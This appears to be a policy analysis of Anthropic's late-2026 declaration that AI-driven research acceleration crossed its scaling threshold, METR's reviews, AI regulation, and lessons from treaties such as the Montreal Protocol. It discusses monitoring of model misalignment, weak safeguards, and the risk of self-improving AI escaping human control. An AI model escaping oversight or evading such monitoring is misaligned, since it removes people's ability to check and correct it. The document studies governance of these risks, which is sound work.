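The second route requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. That rate must also be twice the fastest it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, as opposed to more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further if it continues.

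In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and training methods become three times as efficient, which multiplies the effective scale of training by 3 × 3 = 9. Doubled progress means fitting two such years into one, which multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that, because they also need computing power for their experiments.

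METR's figures show how difficult the definition is to apply. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without AI would have run at about 1.2 times the old rate, and the measured pace is only about 1.6 times that.

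On this rough calculation, Anthropic had nearly doubled its old rate but was well short of doubling the rate it would have had without AI. The calculation is inconclusive, because METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain and the old rate may already have included some help from AI. It does mean that a decision based only on observed progress would have been easy to dispute, and Anthropic relied on the word "expect" instead.

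### What Anthropic announced in November 2026

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares versions of Anthropic's securities filing and shows that the company's position changed over about two weeks. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold and removed a sentence stating that none of its current models exceeded it.

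A day earlier, Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not seem close to replacing all the company's researchers. The two documents are compatible because the filing was about expected progress across the company, while the system card covered only one model.

But the distinction affects what the company has to do. Its rule on outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports refers to a particular model, and Anthropic has not named one that has crossed the threshold. A more helpful passage elsewhere in the policy lists what the company will do at this threshold, and it includes outside review of Risk Reports without mentioning redactions.

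The same passage contains no pause. Most of its other measures correspond to goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap, which the company had last graded in October:

| Plan for this threshold | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ambitious security research | First projects "broadly achieved" |
| Central records of AI development, which AI searches for threats | Unfinished, due in January 2027 |
| Systematic tests of Claude's behaviour | Partly done, with a related goal retired in October |
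| Internal attacks on safeguards that work better than outsiders' attempts | Achieved in a test on biological weapons filters |
| Risk Report on all of these, with outside review | Next report due by February 2027 |

Anthropic declared the threshold met before it had finished the central records that its plan calls for at that point. The original 2023 policy would have stopped the company from training or releasing more capable models while a safeguard was missing, but under the current policy it only had to keep working on the plan.

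The framework may not even have determined when the public found out. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic could have waited until February to publish its next Risk Report, where it normally discusses thresholds. Securities law penalises companies that mislead investors about important risks, and Anthropic was about to sell shares, so the filing probably made the news public sooner.

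### The six-week delay

On 30 November, 20 days after the declaration, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect it against theft. No incident caused the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress.

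Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which delayed some launches. More than 100 employees were moving to safety work, and dozens had already moved in earlier months. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on improving future models.

The 14-day rule directly addresses the risk behind the threshold by giving people time to examine a new model before it helps build the next one. Amodei presented these steps as a voluntary start on the law he wants Congress to pass, and the policy's plan for the threshold doesn't mention a delay or a waiting period. The declaration may have made it harder to carry on as before, but the policy did not require the company to stop.

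Commercial interest mostly weighs against delaying a model. After a close reading of Anthropic's October filing, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that self-improving AI was the core of the company's business plan (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz, the company claimed that it would lose to its rivals without self-improving AI, and had no intention of slowing down alone. A month later Anthropic did slow down alone, at least for six weeks. It had already sold its shares by then, and a public delay also helps a company whose reputation depends on safety. Even so, Constantin quotes Amodei as noting that American developers "are rarely more than a few months apart", so a six-week delay is a real disadvantage.

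### What METR could see

METR's reviews are the best outside check on Anthropic's judgements, but its access varied widely. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the February Risk Report's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that the argument relied on a staff survey too small and crude to show much. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as negative.

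METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it and there was no public sign that the model was automating a key field. By then Opus 4.6 had been on sale for about three months, so the review could not have held back its release.

METR examined a later model, Mythos 5.1, before its release. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access to the model (METR, 2026). METR drafted a summary without pay, and Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the final text.

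METR's researchers read only Anthropic's internal Risk Report for their October review of the risk that models pursue harmful goals of their own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. They agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. That is less reassuring than good safeguards would be, because models keep getting more capable.

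Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples the company had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The November assessment went much deeper. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. This access revealed a difference between the public and private versions of the August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

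METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was literally true of its central estimate but hid how close the result was. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July.

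*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment, including an analysis of what might slow further progress and forecasts for future models. The forecasts matter most, because Anthropic based its decision of 10 November on what it expected from such models. Readers know the conclusion but can't check the main reason for it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report, which would let legislators check that reason without giving the evidence to Anthropic's competitors.

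### Did outside review change any decision?

The reviews did change what Anthropic wrote. After the May review, METR expected the company to revise the public version of its February report. METR had also recommended indicators that would give earlier warning of faster progress, and Anthropic used indicators of this kind in August.

The declaration of 10 November is the best candidate for a larger effect. It came five days after METR published its finding that progress had roughly doubled and that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold in July. But Anthropic had already told investors on 2 November that it might meet the threshold imminently. It may have known METR's findings by then, since the work had ended four days earlier, or it may have reached the same view from its own data. The declaration changed how Anthropic described itself before it changed any model.

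No review is known to have delayed a release, but this is weaker evidence against outside review than it seems, because METR agreed each time that the risk was low and had no reason to ask for a delay. A harder test would come if a reviewer thought a model was too dangerous to release. Anthropic's policy leaves the final decision on a Risk Report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, except when the argument depends heavily on what competitors are doing. A reviewer could object in public, which might embarrass the company, but could not stop the release.

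### What legal duties add

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Within weeks, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not followed its own when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group said the framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

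Under a law like SB 53, a court may have to interpret a company's safety framework, and the company can defend itself by pointing to the framework's vague wording. That gives companies a reason to promise less or to be less precise. The law requires them to cover certain subjects, such as how they assess thresholds and reduce risks, but doesn't set a minimum level of safety.

No fine for breaking a safety framework seems to have been made public. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. That claim could succeed even if OpenAI had fully followed its framework. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that other new lawsuits also accuse AI companies of losing control of their systems.

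Lawsuits usually come after the damage, but they make it risky for a company to rely on a weak framework as its defence. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability for the harm it causes.

The EU's code of practice goes further than SB 53 on paper. Companies that sign it must send the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework, and any update, within five working days. They also commit to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They set the criteria for acceptable risk themselves, but the AI Act separately requires them to reduce systemic risk, so the Office could challenge criteria that are too lenient. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.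 So far, its only known steps have been requests for information.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules forbid a company outright from weakening its safety framework. SB 53 only requires a developer to publish and justify the change, so Anthropic could still have loosened its security footnote in May 2025 if the law had been in force. The EU can object to a weaker framework, but nobody yet knows whether it will.

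The laws also do little about the risk that Anthropic's November declaration concerned. In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, Scott Singer and colleagues argue that California will need to respond to AI that fully automates AI research, get enough information about serious incidents, and strengthen its evaluation system. SB 53 would punish a company for breaking a promise about automated research, but it does not require companies to promise to slow down.

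### The case against Anthropic, and its reply

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic sold its shares to the public, critics led by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week, including the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

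The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites Anthropic's 2023 investor presentation, which promised an algorithm for "AI self-teaching", and the company's disclosure that Claude writes over 90% of its code. It also objects that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and withheld support for California's SB 1047 until legislators weakened the bill. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, wants the company to stop pursuing self-improving AI immediately and campaign for a law that stops its competitors too.

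The signatories don't agree on much else. They include Nate Soares, who wants to halt the development of superintelligence; Guillaume Verdon, who helped found a movement to accelerate technology; and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic. Their views and affiliations don't weaken the factual charges, most of which Anthropic's own documents support. The word "quietly" is unfair to the February 2026 rewrite, which Anthropic announced and explained, but it better fits the changes to the security footnote.

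Anthropic had answered similar criticism in September, after a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives". A spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company also pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the newspaper described as setting out when to slow development. That description fits the 2023 version better than the current one, which commits Anthropic to a delay only in narrow circumstances that depend on its competitors.

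Amodei gave a fuller defence in the November essay, arguing that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices, partly because they compete for the same employees, and that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or some of its lead for its mission. He conceded that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The critics are right that the framework no longer forces the company to stop, but Amodei can point to a delay that no rule required. If Anthropic published the security and alignment results it needs before training starts in January, outsiders could check whether it waited for them.

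## What has scheduled renegotiation achieved between countries?

Anthropic's six-week delay did not apply to other developers, and even a strict American law would not stop a laboratory in China. Governments that want the same limits everywhere have to agree on them. No country has to join a treaty, so negotiators often settle for a modest first text and schedule later meetings to improve it.

What those meetings achieve depends largely on how their decisions become binding. Members of the ozone treaty can tighten its limits by a qualified majority, and the new limits apply to all of them. Reviews of the nuclear treaty and talks on autonomous weapons need consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Under the Paris climate agreement, each country sets its own target. Most international meetings on AI produce no binding decisions.

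### How the ozone treaty tightens its own limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, above all chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Its members revise the limits in four steps, which the secretariat at the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reproduces in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 6* and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*:

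1. At least every four years, members assess whether the limits are adequate. They convene expert panels at least a year beforehand, and the panels have a year to report.
2. The secretariat sends out any proposal for tighter limits at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. Members try to reach consensus. If they can't, two thirds of those voting can adopt the proposal, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
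4. The decision, called an *adjustment*, binds every member, including any that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies them.

No parliament has to ratify an adjustment. Members adopted one set in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and it took effect for all of them on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

Adding a new chemical takes longer because it requires an *amendment*, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members agreed on both adjustments and an amendment in London in 1990. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the adjustments took effect in 1991 and the amendment in 1992. Individual countries can take much longer to ratify. Members agreed in Kigali in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, but the United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022.

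Developed countries had to give up CFCs faster after each of the first two big revisions:

| Agreed in | Cuts from 1986 levels | Complete phase-out |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 20% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 | None |
| 1990 | Steps towards a phase-out | 2000 |
| 1992 | 75% from January 1994 | January 1996 |

The 1987 text also had a well-chosen default. In the original version of the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, the 50% cut would apply unless two thirds of the members voting, representing two thirds of CFC consumption, decided otherwise. A country that wanted to avoid the cut therefore had to win over most of the others and could not simply deadlock a meeting.

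Members have always adopted adjustments by consensus and have never used the two-thirds vote, but a government that knows it can lose a vote has more reason to bargain than one with a veto. Under the original 1987 rules, the majority for an adjustment also had to represent at least half of all consumption, so the United States and western Europe, both big users, were together in little danger of being outvoted.

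### Why ozone was easier than most problems

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, announced in March 1988 that it would phase them out, shortly after a scientific review linked them to ozone loss. A ban threatened DuPont's CFC sales but also created a market for the replacements it expected to sell.

The treaty also restricted trade with countries outside it. The encyclopedia entry *Montreal Protocol* explains that this stopped companies from moving their factories to a non-member country and exporting back to members. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1991, received money from the Multilateral Fund, which describes its history in *The challenge*.

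The limits probably became stricter partly because compliance had become cheap, but the firm dates also gave companies a reason to invest in substitutes. Members later restricted even a replacement that the industry liked. Many firms had switched to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to the ozone layer but still some. The *Summary of Revisions to the Montreal Protocol* shows that members agreed in 1992 to freeze HCFCs in 1996 and phase them out by 2030. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expects the ozone layer to heal fully around the middle of this century.

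### What consensus did to the nuclear reviews

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, has 191 members. Those without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. Every five years or so, members hold a conference to review how well they are keeping these promises. They try to adopt a final document by consensus, but even when they succeed, the document doesn't change the treaty.

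They have mostly struggled. The classification below follows UNIDIR's *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, for the conferences that reached some agreement:

| Result | Conferences |
|---|---|
| Full agreement on the past five years and on future steps | 2000 |
| Agreement with objections on the record | 1975, 1985 |
| Agreement on future steps only | 1995, 2010 |
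| No agreed outcome | 1980, 1990, 2005, 2015, 2022, 2026 |

Even the one full success did not last. In 2000, members agreed on 13 steps towards disarmament, in wording vague enough for every side to claim victory. Several nuclear powers disavowed the steps at the next conference.

The 1995 conference was different because members had to make a decision with legal effect. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and a majority of members could extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. According to NTI's *The NPT Review Process* (2025), some countries without nuclear weapons wanted to extend it by only 25 years, to keep up pressure for disarmament. The nuclear powers badly wanted a permanent treaty, and in return they accepted a set of disarmament principles and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons.

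The countries without nuclear weapons could make that trade only once. Since 1995 the treaty has continued whatever happens at a review conference, so the nuclear powers have had much less to lose if one fails. Extending the treaty for fixed periods would have kept some pressure on them, but it would also have risked losing a ban on new nuclear states that almost everybody wanted to keep.

The most recent NPT review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, cut the draft from 13 pages to eight over four revisions. The deletions listed in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) include references to the urgency of disarmament, to a successor for the expired US-Russian treaty on nuclear arsenals, and to keeping nuclear weapons under human control. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT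 Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments, although they disagreed about much else.

The shorter text still failed. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never have nuclear weapons, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned US and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites. Viet decided there was no consensus and did not put the text forward. The American delegate said Iran had held the members "hostage". Iran's delegate accused the United States and Israel of misusing the conference and criticised the nuclear powers for keeping their arsenals.

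According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), this failure was worse than the one in 2022, when Russia alone blocked agreement, because several countries were now willing to obstruct it. Near the end of the conference, the United States proposed adopting the paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision. China and Russia objected, so members could not agree on those improvements either. The next conference is in 2031.

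Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that the treaty's legal duties remain. This is an advantage of a review clause over an expiry date, since a quarrel about one paragraph did not release any country from the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons. The advantage is smaller for disarmament, because that duty was always vague and the reviews were supposed to make it more specific.

### Climate pledges that arrive late

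Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries must submit a new climate target every five years, and each target is supposed to go further than the last. Countries choose their own targets, and nobody can penalise them for missing one.

Many countries submit their climate targets late. By the first deadline, the end of 2020, 75 parties had sent new or updated targets, covering about 30% of global emissions, according to the UN climate secretariat. The 2021 climate conference in Glasgow asked every country to strengthen its 2030 target within a year, and about 24 had done so as the next conference approached. The next round of targets was due on 10 February 2025, and 13 of 195 parties had submitted by then, according to the news site Carbon Brief. The total had reached 64 by the end of September.

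A new pledge can also repeat the old one. Australia resubmitted its 2030 target unchanged at the end of 2020 and raised it in 2022, after an election brought in a new government. The schedule gave campaigners a date on which to object, but the election seems to have been the decisive cause of the increase. Expected warming has fallen since 2015, probably in part because of the pledges and in part because the price of solar power fell steeply.

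### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision. Countries began discussing them in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 members and restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. The CCW also works by consensus. Its members still agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, but no army depended on those.

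In September 2026 the CCW's expert group met to finish a non-binding text that could lead to negotiations. A majority supported the draft. In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) cited diplomatic sources who said that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions, and that the US position had hardened over six months. The group eventually adopted a weaker version.

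Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed 25 days of treaty negotiations and a draft by the end of 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a slower plan from Peru's ambassador, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. The General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority, but they don't bind anyone.

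The decision was up to the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which ran from 16 November into the early hours of 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) tracks the wording through the final days. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the commentary is partisan, but news reports support its main points.

The countries that wanted a treaty first sought a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. By Thursday evening, other delegations had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday, the proposed protocol was changed to a "framework protocol", then to an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text still called for negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by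 half past three neither remained in the text.

The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the expert group has two years to do this, and members will decide only afterwards whether the result is binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

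### Were Russia and the United States stalling?

Activists accused both governments of blocking stronger language, and mostly blamed Russia for obstruction. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) describes Russia repeatedly raising objections and proposing minor amendments on the last day. Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, called the result "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

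Russia's mission in Geneva did not comment when Le Poidevin asked about its changes in September, and the American mission did not immediately respond. At the conference, Russia argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and that any talks must also respect countries' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and has also argued that existing law provides a framework. One diplomat told Le Poidevin that the United States had lobbied at least six other governments, and took this as a sign that it was trying to reach consensus.

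The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward", since the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Nakamitsu calls the compromise a "significant achievement" but concedes that it may fall short.

A government that openly says existing law is sufficient is expressing a genuine disagreement rather than stalling. It is harder to defend a government that agrees to two more years of drafting after twelve years of talks but refuses to commit to any kind of result. The new mandate could still produce a useful text by 2028, but either country can then veto it, so nobody has to act on the expert group's work. To supporters of a treaty, the process is therefore a delaying tactic, whatever the motives behind it.

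Those supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, without the objectors. Countries did this with landmines in 1997, a year after CCW members had agreed only to restrict them, and with cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties were negotiated quickly, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states began leaving the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main producers would probably have the same weakness, though it might still make such weapons harder to sell and use openly.

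### What the AI summits asked of companies

The first international summit on AI safety took place at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Governments signed a general declaration, and several leading developers agreed to let governments test new models.

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more specific commitments. Sixteen companies, later 20, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. They also agreed to set thresholds above which they would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

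The deadline had some effect. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks in the days before the Paris summit of February 2025, and about 12 of the 20 companies had one by then or soon after. Nobody sanctioned the rest, and the Paris meeting had no formal session to check what the frameworks contained. Its hosts had shifted the emphasis to investment and opportunity. The United States and Britain did not sign the final statement.

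At the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, companies made new voluntary promises, such as sharing statistics on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. Later that month Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause. That is hard to reconcile with what it had signed in Seoul, but no summit had made anyone responsible for objecting. The summits got companies to make written commitments by a deadline, which is more than many advisory bodies have managed, but did not get companies to keep them.

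### What the UN and the Paris Call can require

The General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet in New York in 2027. At the Dialogue, governments, companies and others discuss the panel's findings, and the co-chairs write a summary. Both bodies cover only non-military AI, so the panel can't help settle the argument about weapons.

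Like the expert panels of the Montreal Protocol, the UN's AI panel reports on a schedule and has no power of its own. But the Protocol's members can turn a finding about ozone into a binding limit at their next meeting, while the meeting that receives the AI panel's reports has no limits to adjust.

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, in The Next Web, reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

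Two weeks later, on 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. Two days earlier, governments had declined to start negotiations on autonomous weapons, which Guterres had wanted to begin by the end of 2026. He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to press for the framework.

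| Process | What it can oblige anyone to do |
|---|---|
| AI summits | Nothing; companies and governments make voluntary promises |
| UN scientific panel | Nothing; the panel itself must report every year |
| Global Dialogue | Nothing; the co-chairs write a summary |
| Paris Call | Nothing by law; signatories promise testing and incident alerts |
| Guterres's proposed framework | Nothing yet; governments have not agreed to negotiate it |

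The White House Accord of September is voluntary too. The Paris Call may still be useful, because a company that warns others about a dangerous failure could prevent a second one. Such an agreement places little burden on its members, so it can start without the threat of a vote or a penalty. It will be hard to tell whether the Paris Call is working, because outsiders usually can't see when a company decides not to send a warning.

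### Could AI have a Montreal Protocol?

AI resembles the ozone case in an important way, because few companies can train the most capable models and even fewer make the advanced chips those models need. Governments already restrict exports of these chips, somewhat like the trade measures that kept CFC factories from moving abroad. The comparison is weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can copy.

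Most of the differences between CFCs and AI make limits on AI harder to negotiate. DuPont could replace CFCs with another product, but an AI company has no substitute for a more capable model, because it sells that capability. CFCs also gave no country a military advantage. Governments see AI as a source of economic and military power, and the Geneva talks suggest how they behave when a limit might affect their armed forces.

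AI would also be harder to monitor than CFCs, which end up in the atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there took action. Satellites can find a large data centre, but nobody can tell from outside what model it is training or how dangerous that model is.

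Adjustment is slow compared with AI progress, though much faster than negotiating a new treaty. It takes about 14 months, with six months' notice before a meeting and about eight months afterwards if the UN takes as long as it did in 1995 and 1996. In that time, the length of tasks that AI can complete would double about three times at METR's middle rate. Members could agree on a shorter period.

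The adjustment procedure is the most useful part to copy. Countries could agree once on a treaty with a list of thresholds, such as the amount of computing power that requires an outside evaluation, and let a qualified majority change the numbers later. The leading countries would have to accept the voting rule. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15%. If a majority had to represent half of all computing power, as the 1987 ozone rule required for consumption, the United States could block any change alone, but China could not. Raising the requirement to 90% would give each of them a veto, so the treaty would depend on consensus between the two countries that most need to be bound by it.
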